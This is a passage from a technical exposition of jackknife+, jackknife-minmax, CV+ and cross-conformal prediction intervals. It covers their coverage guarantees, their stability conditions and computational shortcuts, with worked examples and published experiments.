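In this construction, nearly a fraction 2α of the points are hard (about 20% for α = 0.1) and the rest are easy. Easy points have response 0, which the procedure predicts exactly, and hard points have a large response τ. Each point's input also contains a random number c between −1 and 1 and a random sign, +1 or −1. At a hard point, the procedure predicts τ times c times the product of the signs of all its training points. This prediction is almost always below τ.

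The hard points with the lowest c have the largest errors if the product of the signs is +1, and those with the highest c do if it is −1. Leaving out a training point with a negative sign flips the product, so the test point is compared with about half the hard training points under one order and with the other half under the reverse order. A hard test point that beats 30% of its hard opponents under one order beats about 70% under the other, so it beats about half of them overall. It also beats all the easy points. With α = 0.1, it therefore beats about 80% + 10% = 90% of its opponents, which is about as many as a point must beat to be strange. The response lies above all the predictions, so these wins are all on the same side, and the interval misses nearly every hard point.

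The construction makes the hard points slightly rarer than 2α so that random variation does not leave them just short of the required wins. This accounts for much of the extra term 6√(log n / n), which is large for ordinary sample sizes. At α = 0.1, the bound drops below 100% only when n is above about 8,100, and below the 90% target only when n is above about 38,000. Reaching 81% takes about 5.6 million points. Barber and colleagues say that a more careful construction would improve the constant 6. For a sample of a few hundred independent points, their theorem does not establish how far coverage can fall below 1−α.

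### The jackknife can miss every time

The plain jackknife has zero coverage in the odd-and-even example, where the model's prediction jumps with each added point. Its interval also never contains the response in an example by Barber and colleagues, where the model gets worse only gradually.

In one example where the jackknife interval fails, the inputs are normally distributed and every response is 0. The fitted model predicts 0 at each training input and the number of training points everywhere else. With n = 100, each leave-one-out model has 99 training points and predicts 99 at the point left out, so every residual is 99. The full model predicts 100 at the test input. The jackknife interval is therefore 100 ± 99, or [1, 199], which misses the response of 0. The interval misses 0 at every sample size from two upward, as long as α is at least 1/(n+1), so that the interval is finite.

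Adding one training point increases the error by only about 1%, but it does so at every test point, so the test error is larger than every residual. The leave-one-out predictions are all 99, so the jackknife+ interval is 99 ± 99, or [0, 198], which contains the response at its left endpoint.

Widening the jackknife interval by a fixed margin does not solve the problem. Suppose the margin is 5 on each side and the procedure predicts six times the number of training points. With 100 training points and every response equal to 0, the full model predicts 600 and the leave-one-out residuals are all 594, so the widened interval starts at 600 − 594 − 5 = 1 and still misses 0.

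### Why the jackknife-minmax reaches 1−α

The proof for the jackknife-minmax uses a tournament whose games are harder to win. For each point i, let Mᵢ be the smallest of its errors Rᵢⱼ over all opponents j. Point i now beats point j only if Mᵢ > Rⱼᵢ, where Rⱼᵢ is point j's error in their game. As before, a strange point has at least (1−α)(n+1) wins.

Suppose there are s strange points, and let i be the one with the smallest Mᵢ. For any other strange point j,

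Rⱼᵢ ≥ Mⱼ ≥ Mᵢ,

because Mⱼ is the smallest of point j's errors and Mᵢ is the smallest among the strange points. Point i therefore beats no other strange point. All its wins are against the n+1−s points that are not strange, so

n + 1 − s ≥ (1−α)(n+1),

which gives s ≤ α(n+1). By exchangeability, the test point is strange with probability at most α.

We still have to show that a miss makes the test point strange. If the response lies above the minmax interval, it exceeds every leave-one-out prediction by more than q, the k-th smallest residual, so even the test point's smallest error is larger than q. At least k training points have residuals of q or less, so the test point beats all of them and is strange. The same argument applies to a response below the interval, so coverage is at least 1−α.

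In the ten-point example, this rules out the cycle. A, B and C each have a smallest error of 1, which does not exceed any of their errors against each other, so each has only seven wins. When A is the test point, the predictions are 8 and 9 and q is 1. The minmax interval is [7, 10], which just includes the response. The method covers all ten points, against a target of 80%.

Coverage above the target usually comes with wider intervals, as in the nine-point example. In the least squares simulations by Barber and colleagues, minmax coverage exceeded the 90% target for every number of inputs they tried, and it was generally too high on their three real data sets. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) also describes minmax as too conservative in practice. Barber and colleagues recommend the jackknife+ despite its weaker guarantee.

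An analyst who needs a guarantee of 1−α can also run the jackknife+ with α/2 in place of α. In the nine-point example, this means running it at 0.1, so the interval extends from the smallest lower value to the largest upper value, [6.6, 13.7]. Its length is 7.1, compared with 9.5 for the minmax interval. Since ℓ is now 1, at most one of the ten points can be strange, so the guaranteed coverage is 90%, compared with 80% for minmax.

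The jackknife+ interval is not always shorter in this comparison. If the largest residual in the example were 20 instead of 2.5, the jackknife+ interval at the stricter level would be [−9.7, 30.3]. The minmax interval would still be [5.5, 15.0], because its margin is the eighth smallest residual, which does not depend on the largest.

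## When coverage is close to the target, and when it is not

The coverage of the jackknife+ is usually close to 1−α when the model is stable. We need a precise definition of stability to say how close.

### Stability at new points and at training points

Barber and colleagues measure stability with two numbers, a tolerance ε and a failure probability ν. A fitting procedure has (ε, ν) *out-of-sample stability* if, for each training point i,

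P(|f̂(Xₙ₊₁) − f̂₋ᵢ(Xₙ₊₁)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − ν.

This condition compares the full model with a leave-one-out model at a test point that neither was trained on. If ε is 0.1 days and ν is 0.01, removing one patient from the training data changes a new patient's predicted stay by more than 0.1 days with probability at most 1%. This probability averages over training sets and test points, so the same procedure can be stable for one data distribution or sample size and unstable for another.

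*In-sample stability* makes the comparison at the removed point itself:

P(|f̂(Xᵢ) − f̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − ν.

This is a much stronger condition, because f̂ was trained on the response Yᵢ and f̂₋ᵢ was not. A model that predicts the response of the closest training point has the first kind of stability but not the second. Removing one of 10,000 training points leaves the prediction at a new input unchanged unless the removed point was the closest one. But the prediction at the removed point always switches from that point's own response to a neighbour's, so it typically changes by about the difference between two noisy responses.

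Any model that fits much of the noise in its training data has this problem. Ridge regression has both kinds of stability because its penalty limits the influence of each point. Sparse regression methods, which set many coefficients to exactly zero, cannot have in-sample stability, according to a 2012 theorem by Xu and colleagues that Barber and colleagues cite.

### What stability guarantees

The jackknife and the jackknife+ need only out-of-sample stability to get close to the target. Barber and colleagues prove this for independent draws from any distribution. If the procedure has (ε, ν) out-of-sample stability, then

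- the jackknife interval, widened by ε on each side, has coverage of at least 1 − α − 2√ν
- the jackknife+ interval, widened by 2ε on each side, has coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν.

The larger numbers for the jackknife+ come from the way the proof works and don't mean that it performs worse.

The proof starts with an ideal version of the jackknife that we could run only if we knew the test response. We add the test point to the data, leave out each of the n+1 points in turn and compute the error on the omitted point. The n+1 errors are exchangeable, so by the rank argument this ideal jackknife has exactly the coverage level we choose. We choose 1 − α − √ν, slightly below the target of 1 − α.

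Next, we compare the ideal residuals with the real ones. For training point i, the ideal model is trained on the same data as f̂₋ᵢ plus the test point, and neither uses point i. By stability, their errors on point i differ by more than ε with probability at most ν. The share of residuals that differ this much is therefore at most ν on average, so by Markov's inequality it reaches √ν with probability at most √ν. When it stays below √ν, the real interval, widened by ε, contains the ideal one. The coverage guarantee drops by √ν because we lower the target and by another √ν because the comparison can fail, or 2√ν in total. To get from the jackknife to the jackknife+, we compare the predictions f̂(x) and f̂₋ᵢ(x) in the same way, which widens the interval by another ε and lowers the guarantee by another 2√ν.

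The widening matters in the earlier example where every response is 0 and the model predicts six times the number of training points. Removing a point always changes the prediction by 6, so ε is 6 and ν is 0. The jackknife interval just missed the response with a margin of 5, and a margin of 6 is exactly enough to include it. For responses with continuous noise, a small widening hardly affects coverage. If the density of the response given the input never exceeds c, the jackknife+ without widening loses at most a further 4εc in coverage. For normal noise with standard deviation 1 and ε = 0.01, this further loss is at most 1.6 percentage points.

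If a procedure has both in-sample and out-of-sample stability, even the naive interval, which uses the errors on the training data, has coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν when widened by 2ε. But assuming in-sample stability amounts to assuming that a margin of 2ε makes up for overfitting.

| Method | No assumptions | Out-of-sample stability | Both kinds of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | no guarantee | no guarantee | about 1−α |
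| Jackknife | no guarantee | about 1−α | about 1−α |
| Jackknife+ | 1−2α | about 1−α | about 1−α |
| Jackknife-minmax | 1−α | 1−α | 1−α |

Before the jackknife+ was introduced, Steinberger and Leeb (2018) proved in *Conditional predictive inference for stable algorithms* that jackknife intervals approach the target coverage as the sample grows if the model is stable. Their proof requires continuous noise that is independent of the inputs, so it does not cover noise that is larger for some inputs than for others. The later theorem has no such condition and holds at every sample size.

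### Nearest neighbours

We can calculate the stability of a K-nearest-neighbour model exactly. The model predicts the average response of the K training points closest to a new input, so removing point i changes the prediction only if i is one of those K points, which has probability K/n. The model therefore has out-of-sample stability with ε = 0 and ν = K/n for any data distribution, even if its predictions are poor. Because ε is zero, the intervals do not need to be widened.

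With K = 10 and n = 10,000, ν is 0.001 and 4√ν is 0.126. The jackknife+ therefore loses at most 12.6 percentage points of coverage, so at a 90% target the theorem guarantees 77.4%. That is less than the 80% that the jackknife+ guarantees without assuming stability. The theorem improves on this worst-case bound only if 4√ν is below α, which here requires more than 16,000 training points. Reducing the maximum loss to one percentage point would require 1.6 million. The theorem is more useful for the plain jackknife, because it guarantees 83.7% coverage where there was no guarantee before.

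The actual loss of coverage is much smaller. Exactly ten of the 10,000 leave-one-out models make a different prediction at the test input from the full model. Changing ten values in a list moves any position in the sorted list by at most ten places, so each end of the jackknife+ interval is within ten places of the corresponding end of the jackknife interval. In the comparison with the ideal jackknife, adding the test point changes the residuals of only those training points that have it among their ten nearest neighbours. With a single input variable, there are at most ten such points on each side, or 20 in total. The two steps together give a shift of at most 30 places out of 10,001, so the coverage is at least 89.7%.

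The general theorem is much weaker because it uses only the average number of affected points and must also cover cases where the changes all occur together. It explains why stable models have coverage near the target, but its numbers are too pessimistic to use as estimates for ordinary sample sizes.

### The original experiments

Barber and colleagues tested the methods in the least squares simulation described earlier, where stability varies with the number of inputs. They used 100 training points and a 90% coverage target, and averaged the results over 50 training sets with 100 test points each. When the model had more coefficients than data points, they used the solution with the smallest coefficients.

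With far fewer than 100 inputs, the jackknife and the jackknife+ gave intervals of nearly identical width, and both covered about 90%. Near 100 inputs, the data barely determine the coefficients, and removing one point can change them greatly. The jackknife's coverage fell to about 50% at 100 inputs and stayed well below the target for slightly larger numbers. The jackknife+ still covered about 90%, with intervals only slightly wider. With many more than 100 inputs, the two methods agreed again, because the smallest-coefficient solution is stable when inputs clearly outnumber data points.

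Stability is sufficient for coverage near 1−α but not necessary, since the jackknife+ still covered about 90% on average where least squares was least stable. Split conformal prediction also covered about 90% throughout, but its intervals were often wider. They were widest near 50 inputs because the method trains on only half of the data.

The same paper compares the methods on three real data sets:

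| Data set | Size | Inputs | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 communities | 99 | violent crime rate |
| BlogFeedback | 52,397 blog posts | 280 | comments in the next 24 hours (log scale) |
| Medical Expenditure Panel Survey | 33,005 people | 107 | use of health care (log scale) |

From each dataset, Barber and colleagues drew 200 training points at random, tested on the rest and repeated this 20 times. They used ridge regression, random forests with 20 trees and small neural networks. The jackknife and the jackknife+ both covered very close to 90% of the responses, with intervals of similar width. The jackknife+ had slightly higher coverage and slightly wider intervals for the less stable models. The naive method covered too few responses in some settings.

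The jackknife typically gave the narrowest intervals, followed by the jackknife+, CV+ and split conformal. CV+ is the jackknife+ with folds left out instead of single points, and these tests used ten folds. Split conformal intervals were about as wide as jackknife+ intervals in some settings and much wider in others. The tests had only 200 points and about 100 or more inputs, which favoured methods that use all the data for training.

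Random sampling made the training and test points exchangeable, so these results don't measure how well the intervals perform when new data differ in distribution from the training data. The results are also averages over training sets, and coverage may differ from that average for the single training set an analyst usually has.

### Coverage for the training set in hand

The guarantees so far limit only the average miss rate over training sets. An average of 10% could mean that every training set has a miss rate of about 10%, or that one training set in ten gives intervals that always miss and the other nine give intervals that never miss. *Training-conditional coverage* is the coverage for a given training set, and we want it near the target for nearly all training sets.

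Split conformal prediction achieves this with a large calibration set, whatever the model and the distribution. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, prove that no similar guarantee exists for the jackknife+ or for full conformal prediction. For any data distribution whose inputs vary continuously, they construct a fitting procedure with which the jackknife+ misses almost every future response for a share of training sets of at least

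α − 6√(log n / n).

In large samples with α = 0.1, this approaches one training set in ten.

In this construction, each input has a number on a dial, like a clock's, and all numbers are equally likely. To predict at x, the procedure adds the number for x to the numbers for all its training points, wrapping around the dial as needed. If the total lands in a particular tenth of the dial, the prediction is 0. Otherwise it is 2B, where B is so large that the absolute value of a response almost never reaches it.

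When f̂₋ᵢ predicts at its left-out point, the total contains the numbers of all n training points, whichever point we left out. All these predictions are therefore the same. For about one training set in ten, they are all 0 and every residual is below B. At a test input, the total for f̂₋ᵢ contains the test point's number in place of point i's, so it lands in a different part of the dial for different i. About nine in ten of the models predict 2B. Subtracting a residual smaller than B leaves a value above B, so the lower end of the interval is above B and the interval misses the response. This happens at every test input, because it depends on the total for the training set. (The special part of the dial is slightly smaller than a tenth, so that random variation does not leave too few models predicting 2B.)

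The theorem is informative only for large samples. At α = 0.1, its formula is positive only when n is above about 38,000. Nobody would use such a procedure in practice, but the problem also arises with ordinary least squares. In simulations by Bian and Barber with about as many inputs as data points, the coverage of the jackknife+ varied widely between training sets. Its average coverage had stayed near 90% in the same setting in the original experiments, so the average there can be good even when coverage is poor for many training sets.

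CV+ does have a training-conditional guarantee, because the residuals within a fold all come from one model that used none of the points in that fold. Given the model, these residuals are independent, and with many of them their quantiles settle down. Leave-one-out residuals lack this independence, since point i helps to train the model that predicts point j and vice versa. But the guarantee for CV+ is weak. With K folds of m points each, the miss rate is at most

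2α + √(2 log(K/δ) / m)

for at least a share 1−δ of training sets. With ten folds of 1,000 points and a 90% target, this gives coverage of about 70% for 95% of training sets.

### How stability restores the guarantee

Bian and Barber conjectured that stability would be enough to give the jackknife+ training-conditional coverage. Liang and Barber (2023), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, prove it, using a version of stability that involves many points at once. Let β be the average change in the prediction at a new input when we add m points to a training set of n−1. If we widen the jackknife+ interval by γ on each side, its miss rate is below

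α + 3√(log(1/δ) / (2 min{n, m})) + 2(2β/γ)^(1/3)

for at least a share 1 − 3δ − (2β/γ)^(1/3) of training sets.

The number m appears because the proof uses m hypothetical extra data points and estimates the true miss rate by the share of them that the intervals miss. A single point would be useless for this, so m has to be large. But adding more points changes predictions more, which increases β. For the ten-nearest-neighbour model with 10,000 points, removing one point changes 0.1% of predictions, whereas adding 1,000 points changes about 61% of them, usually by replacing one or two of the ten neighbours.

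Like the bound for average coverage, this bound is loose. With n = 10,000, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the formula would allow a miss rate of 24.4% at a 90% target even if the added points changed no predictions. But if the average effect of one training point on the prediction shrinks to zero as n grows, then for nearly all training sets the miss rate exceeds α by an amount that also shrinks to zero. The widening can shrink to zero too, and it is unnecessary if the response has a bounded density.

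Liang and Barber also show that it is enough for predictions to stay similar when we replace training points instead of adding them. This works because the jackknife+ fits all its models on n−1 training points. For example, a model that always predicts the number of its training points meets this condition, even though its prediction changes whenever we add a point.

*Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability* appeared at about the same time as Liang and Barber's work and gives finite-sample guarantees for both the jackknife and the jackknife+. It allows fitting procedures that depend on the order of the data, but makes some mild assumptions about the data distribution that Liang and Barber avoid.

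*Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (Amann, 2025) considers full conformal prediction in which each point's error comes from a model that was not trained on that point. If the model is stable, this method has the same large-sample training-conditional guarantee as leave-one-out cross-conformal prediction, the jackknife+ and the jackknife. An analyst with a stable model and plenty of data therefore gains nothing in asymptotic coverage by using the method that needs the most computation. For slightly widened full conformal sets, the result holds for all values of α at once, so the analyst may choose α after looking at the training data.

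### Recent measurements

In *PRESCCO*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured both average coverage and coverage for single training sets. They wanted to find patients with Huntington disease whose test scores are unusual for how far their disease has progressed. They simulated 1,000 studies of 1,000 patients each, with a 90% coverage target. The jackknife+ covered 89.9% of new patients on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point between studies. For split conformal prediction, which calibrated on only 500 patients, the standard deviation was 1.4 points. With a stable model and a sample of this size, coverage in a single study is thus usually within two points of the target.

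The results on real patients were much worse. Han and colleagues computed intervals from about 2,100 patients and tested them on 702 others, using four test scores and three ways of centring the intervals. The jackknife+ covered less than 90% in all twelve cases, with coverage between 84% and 88% for three scores and about 75% for the fourth, a composite of motor, cognitive and daily function. Split conformal prediction covered between 88% and 90%.

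Han and colleagues point out that the jackknife+ guarantees 80% coverage only on average across studies, so 75% coverage in one study does not contradict the theorem. But ordinary variation between studies is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 15 points from the target, since the standard deviation in their simulations was one point. For the composite score, the jackknife+ intervals were about as wide as the split conformal ones, so they must have been centred less accurately. The two methods used different estimators, and the jackknife+ models were fitted only to the 23% of patients whose disease became clinically detectable before follow-up ended. Even so, if the model was stable and the test patients were exchangeable with the training patients, the leave-one-out residuals should have reflected the poor centring and widened the intervals. The experiment does not show which of these conditions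 failed, or whether something else in the analysis was the cause.

### Can we check stability for a neural network?

Without further assumptions, there is currently no way to certify that a modern neural network is stable. Liang and Barber note that most modern algorithms are too complex to analyze theoretically. They also cite a 2023 result by Kim and Barber, who proved that any test that certifies stability without assumptions can have little more power than random guessing. A black-box procedure may behave well on every data set we try and still change sharply in response to some data point we have not seen.

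We can still check for signs of instability by comparing the leave-one-out predictions at each test input with the full model's prediction. This takes almost no extra work because the jackknife+ already requires the leave-one-out predictions. In the nine-point example, the models fitted without point 7 and without point 8 would stand out. Large differences suggest instability, but their absence in one data set does not prove that the procedure is stable. For neural networks, differences can also come from random starting values and the random order of training, which can change predictions even when the data stay the same.

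Without evidence of stability, one option is to use a procedure that is stable by construction, such as bagging. Bagging trains many models on random resamples of the data and averages their predictions, which limits the influence of any single training point. It can stabilize even an unstable network, but each bagged model requires training many networks, and the jackknife+ needs n bagged models.

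## Getting the intervals without refitting the model n times

Suppose that we have 2,000 training points and a model that takes one minute to fit. The jackknife+ then needs 33 hours of computing. For a bagged ensemble of 100 such models it needs 200,000 fits, or more than four months. Barber and colleagues compare methods by how often we have to fit a model and how often we have to evaluate a fitted one. With 500 test points, and a grid of 200 candidate responses for full conformal prediction, the counts are:

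| Method | Model fits | Fitting time | Evaluations per test point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | 1 minute | 1 |
| CV+ with ten folds | 10 | 10 minutes | 10 |
| Jackknife | 2,001 | 33 hours | 1 |
| Jackknife+ and jackknife-minmax | 2,000 | 33 hours | 2,000 |
| Full conformal | 100,000 | 69 days | 400,200 |

All methods except full conformal prediction also need up to 2,000 evaluations to compute the residuals, but these are done once and reused for every test point. The fits don't depend on each other, so 100 machines would finish the jackknife+ in 20 minutes.

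Fitting the models usually takes most of the computation. Nearest-neighbour methods are an exception because they have nothing to fit, so all the computation goes into finding each test point's neighbours. Evaluation time also matters when a system has to answer quickly, since the jackknife+ runs 2,000 models for every prediction.

### Leaving out folds instead of points

CV+ divides the training data at random into K folds of m = n/K points each and fits one model without each fold. The residual Rᵢ is the error at point i of the model that did not use i's fold, and the same model supplies the prediction at x that goes with Rᵢ. The interval then combines these values in the same way as the jackknife+, which is the case K = n. (If the data come from several environments, leaving out whole environments needs only one fit per environment, but the folds are then no longer random.)

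Barber and colleagues prove that CV+ has coverage of at least 1 − 2α − √(2/n) for any number of folds. With 2,000 points and a 90% target, this is 76.8%. It combines two bounds:

- Averaging one p-value per fold gives at least 1 − 2α − 2(1 − 1/K)/(n/K + 1), which is useful for a few large folds.
- The tournament argument gives at least 1 − 2α − (1 − K/n)/(K + 1), which is useful for many small folds.

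With ten folds, the averaging bound guarantees 79.1%. The combined guarantee is weakest at around 30 folds, where it is about three points below 80%.

To extend the tournament to folds, we imagine that the test point belongs to an extra fold of m points. Two points play each other only if they are in different folds, and the model for their game leaves out both folds. Each point plays n games, and a strange point again fails to win at most ℓ − 1 of them. A strange point has at most m − 1 others in its own fold, so s strange points play at least s(s − m)/2 games among themselves. Hence s(s − m)/2 ≤ s(ℓ − 1), which gives

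s ≤ 2ℓ − 2 + m.

For m = 1, this is the earlier limit of 2ℓ − 1. Larger folds allow more strange points because points in the same fold are never compared with each other.

CV+ intervals are usually slightly wider than jackknife+ intervals, because each model trains on fewer points and makes larger errors. The difference depends on how much the model would gain from more data. For least squares with 100 points and 5 inputs, the formula for the average squared error on a new point implies that training on 90 points (ten-fold CV+) instead of 99 (jackknife+) increases the typical error by 0.3%. With 50 inputs, the increase is about 6% for ten folds and more than 15% for five.

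Coverage is typically at or slightly above the target. One reason is that each residual measures the error of a single model, while the interval surrounds the predictions of K models that together used all the data. The middle of these predictions tends to be closer to the response than any one of them.

### Cross-conformal sets and their gaps

Cross-conformal prediction also has a version with folds, which is older than CV+. In *Cross-conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) wanted to calibrate on the whole training set while still fitting each model on 80% or 90% of it. The note has no coverage theorem and relies on tests with Spambase, a standard email data set.

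As in the leave-one-out case, cross-conformal prediction drops a candidate response that lies outside at least k of the training points' small intervals. Every candidate above or below the CV+ interval lies outside at least k of these small intervals, so the cross-conformal set always lies inside the CV+ interval.

The cross-conformal set can be much smaller than the CV+ interval, because a candidate may lie above some of the small intervals and below the others. Suppose there are two folds of 50 points, their models predict 0 and 10 at x, and the residuals in each fold are 0.02, 0.04, …, 1.00. For a 90% target, the CV+ interval is [−0.82, 10.82]. The candidate 5 lies inside it but outside all 100 small intervals, so cross-conformal prediction drops it and returns [−0.82, 0.82] together with [9.18, 10.82]. The gap comes from the disagreement between the two models and is not evidence that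 the response has two typical values.

Both coverage bounds for CV+ also hold for cross-conformal sets. In 2020, Vovk proposed a version that avoids the factor 2 by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 when the candidate is the true response. By Markov's inequality, it reaches 1/α with probability at most α. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so the e-values from the folds can be averaged and coverage is still at least 1−α.

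But e-values can give very wide sets. One possible e-value for a fold is the candidate's error divided by the average of that error and the fold's m residuals. If each fold has 50 points and an average residual of 1, a set with 90% target coverage excludes a candidate only when its error is above about 12.

Gasparin and Ramdas (2025), in *Improving the statistical efficiency of cross-conformal prediction*, keep the p-values and combine them more efficiently. They start from a modified cross-conformal set, which keeps a candidate if the average of its K p-values exceeds α and has coverage of at least 1−2α. They then make this set smaller in two ways:

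- The sequential version goes through the folds in order and requires the running average of the p-values to exceed α after every fold. This is valid because the p-values are exchangeable when the folds have equal size.
- The randomized version draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and requires the average to exceed α(2 − U), a threshold between α and 2α.

Both versions still guarantee coverage of 1−2α. Gasparin and Ramdas tested them by predicting how often readers shared online news articles, with 10,000 training points, ten folds and a 90% target. With linear regression, the modified set covered 90.3% of responses, the sequential version 89.9% and the randomized version 85.1%. The sequential sets were slightly smaller than the modified ones, and the randomized sets were clearly smaller.

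The randomized version gives smaller sets mainly because it gives up some of the modified set's coverage above the guarantee. An analyst who is satisfied with 80% coverage could instead run split conformal prediction at 2α, which needs only one fit. On the news data, this covered 80.0% with the smallest sets. With little data, however, split conformal can give larger sets. In simulations with 100 points and five folds, a combination of the two new versions gave smaller sets than split conformal at 2α for 25 to 60 inputs, where split conformal has only 50 points to estimate the coefficients.

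The same simulations show that the number of folds can create instability. With five folds, each model is fitted to 80 training points, so least squares is unstable when there are around 80 inputs. At that number of inputs, the average size of the ordinary cross-conformal sets jumped to 307, although the noise had variance 1.

The new versions also add randomness through the order of the folds or the draw of U. Gasparin and Ramdas warn against "interval-hacking", where an analyst reruns the procedure until the interval is short. Their improvements don't help leave-one-out methods, because a fold with a single point has a p-value of either 1/2 or 1. The average can therefore never fall to 0.1, and the modified set keeps every candidate.

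Stability helps cross-conformal prediction as well as the jackknife+. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) uses stability to prove an asymptotic coverage guarantee for cross-conformal prediction. Amann shows that for stable scores, leave-one-out cross-conformal sets become equivalent to full conformal sets as the sample grows.

### Ensembles that already contain leave-one-out models

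When bagging draws n points with replacement for each of its B models, each training point is missing from about 37% of the resamples. The average of the models trained without point i can therefore serve as f̂₋ᵢ. Kim and colleagues use these averages in the jackknife+ formula and call the method the jackknife+-after-bootstrap.

The method needs no fits beyond those for the ensemble. With 2,000 training points and 100 models, it takes 100 fits instead of 200,000, and each leave-one-out ensemble has about 37 members. For each test point, we evaluate the 100 models once and compute 2,000 different averages of their predictions. The method allows any base model and any rule for combining predictions, such as a mean or a median, as long as neither depends on the order of its inputs.

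The 1−2α guarantee holds on the unusual condition that the number of models B is random. The tournament argument requires the test point to have the same role as each training point. With a fixed B, all B resamples omit the test point, because we draw them from the training data. The number that omit a given training point is random and usually smaller, so the test point is distinguishable from the training points.

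We can restore the symmetry by imagining that we draw a larger number B̃ of resamples from all n+1 points, including the test point, and discard those that contain it. All n+1 points then have the same role. The number of resamples remaining has a binomial distribution, with success probability (1 − 1/(n+1))ⁿ for resamples of size n. We cannot resample the test point, but we get the same result by drawing B from this distribution and then taking B resamples of the training data. With B̃ = 272, B averages about 100, with a standard deviation of about 8. The coverage guarantee averages over the draw of B as well as over the data.

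In practice, it should hardly matter whether the number of models, say 100, is fixed or random. Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee for a fixed number B under *ensemble stability*, which means that each leave-one-out average is within ε of its expected value over all possible resamples with probability at least 1−δ. If we widen the interval by 2ε on each side, coverage is at least 1 − 2α − 4√δ. Averages of bounded predictions satisfy ensemble stability when B is large enough, even if the base model is very sensitive to single data points, but B may have to be large. For a tolerance of a tenth of the prediction range and a coverage loss of at most five percentage points, the inequality in their proof requires about 2,600 models.

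Kim and colleagues tested the method on the data sets and model types from the original jackknife+ experiments. Coverage was close to the 90% target. They also ran the jackknife+ with a separate ensemble for every left-out point. Neither method had consistently narrower intervals, so sharing models between the leave-one-out ensembles did not visibly widen them. Compared with a single model, bagging narrowed the intervals for random forests and in some cases for neural networks. The tests used only 40 training points and 10 random splits because the version with separate ensembles was slow.

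### Exact formulas for linear smoothers

For some models, one fit is enough to compute the leave-one-out models exactly. In a linear smoother, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training responses, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Let hᵢ(x) be the weight of Yᵢ in the full model's prediction at x. For least squares and for ridge regression with a fixed penalty, the signed leave-one-out error is

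Sᵢ = (Yᵢ − f̂(Xᵢ)) / (1 − hᵢ(Xᵢ)),

and the leave-one-out prediction at a test input is

f̂₋ᵢ(x) = f̂(x) − hᵢ(x)Sᵢ.

In the earlier example with 100 points and 50 inputs, the weights hᵢ(Xᵢ) average 0.5. A point with this weight and a training error of 1 has a leave-one-out error of 2, which matches the earlier finding that new errors are about twice as large as training errors. If the model passes through a point whatever its response is, hᵢ(Xᵢ) is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

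Since the formulas are exact, the intervals keep the full 1−2α coverage guarantee. Barber and colleagues note similar shortcuts for computing the residuals in kernel ridge regression, kernel smoothing and smoothing splines. If an analyst uses all the data to choose the ridge penalty, the exact guarantee no longer holds, because each leave-one-out model then depends on its left-out point through the penalty.

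### One Newton step from the full fit

Logistic regression, robust regression and many other models have no exact formula, but we can approximate their leave-one-out versions. Cong and Liu (2026), in *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out*, do this for models that minimize a smooth convex loss plus a smooth penalty. At the fitted coefficients θ̂, the slope of this total is zero. Removing point i makes the slope nonzero, and the approximation takes one Newton step towards the new minimum:

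θ̃₋ᵢ = θ̂ + J⁻¹xᵢ ℓ′ᵢ / (1 − xᵢᵀJ⁻¹xᵢ ℓ″ᵢ).

Here xᵢ is the vector of inputs, ℓ′ᵢ and ℓ″ᵢ are the first and second derivatives of point i's loss with respect to its linear predictor xᵢᵀθ, and J is the matrix of second derivatives of the total. We invert J once and reuse the inverse for every point. For squared loss with a ridge penalty, the total is quadratic, so one step reaches the minimum and gives the exact formula.

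The approximation breaks the symmetry that the tournament needs, because it starts from a fit that used point i but not the test point. Cong and Liu therefore prove an asymptotic guarantee, with coverage of at least 1 − 2α − o(1) for the jackknife+ and 1 − α − o(1) for the minmax version, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero. Their main conditions are:

- The inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution, possibly with correlated variables.
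- The number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of points.
- The penalty includes a ridge term.
- The response has no sharp concentrations of probability.

Under these conditions, the error in the leave-one-out predictions at a new input shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the number of inputs, for all i at once. The result no longer holds for every data distribution, so it loses the main attraction of the jackknife+.

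The approximation was very accurate in the experiments. With 100 simulated training points and 50 to 200 inputs, it ran 4 to 19 times as fast as the exact jackknife+. Coverage differed by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the overlap between the two intervals, measured as their intersection divided by their union, averaged more than 99.7%. On the concrete-strength data, the approximation cut the time from 1.73 to 0.07 seconds and left coverage at 96.6%. These were small, regularized linear models. The theory does not cover deep networks, because their loss is not convex, and for a network with a million parameters the matrix J would have a trillion entries.

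### A bound on the change instead of a refit

Lee and Zhang (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction*, also fit only one model, but they keep a finite-sample guarantee of 1−α coverage. Their method approximates full conformal prediction, and the left-out point is the test point. They avoid refitting with the test point by using a bound τᵢ on how much adding it to the training data, with any response, could change the error at point i.

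The interval is f̂(x) ± (q + τ), where q is the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest of the training errors after adding τᵢ to each, and τ is the bound at the test point. It contains the full conformal set because τ and the τᵢ cover the largest changes that refitting could cause. In effect, this is the naive interval plus a known allowance for overfitting. Each test point requires n+1 bounds, which usually take little time to compute compared with a fit. An earlier method by Ndiaye (2022) used a similar bound but needed a new fit for every test point.

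The method is useful only if the bounds are small. For a model that minimizes an average loss plus a penalty, Lee and Zhang derive a bound proportional to 1/(λ(n+1)), where λ is the strength of the penalty. For a linear model with absolute-error loss, 2,000 points and inputs whose squared length is 10, the bounds are 0.02 when λ = 1 and extend the interval by 0.04 on each side. When λ = 0.01, they extend it by 4 on each side. A stronger penalty extends the interval less but may make the predictions worse.

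The loss must also have a limited slope for every possible response. Absolute-error loss qualifies, but squared loss does not if responses are unbounded, because one extreme response could move the model arbitrarily far. For stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model one data point at a time, the bound is proportional to the learning rate times the number of passes through the data, so it does not shrink with n unless the analyst reduces one of these. Lee and Zhang also give a bound without convexity, which can cover neural networks but still requires known limits on the slope of the loss and on how fast that slope changes.

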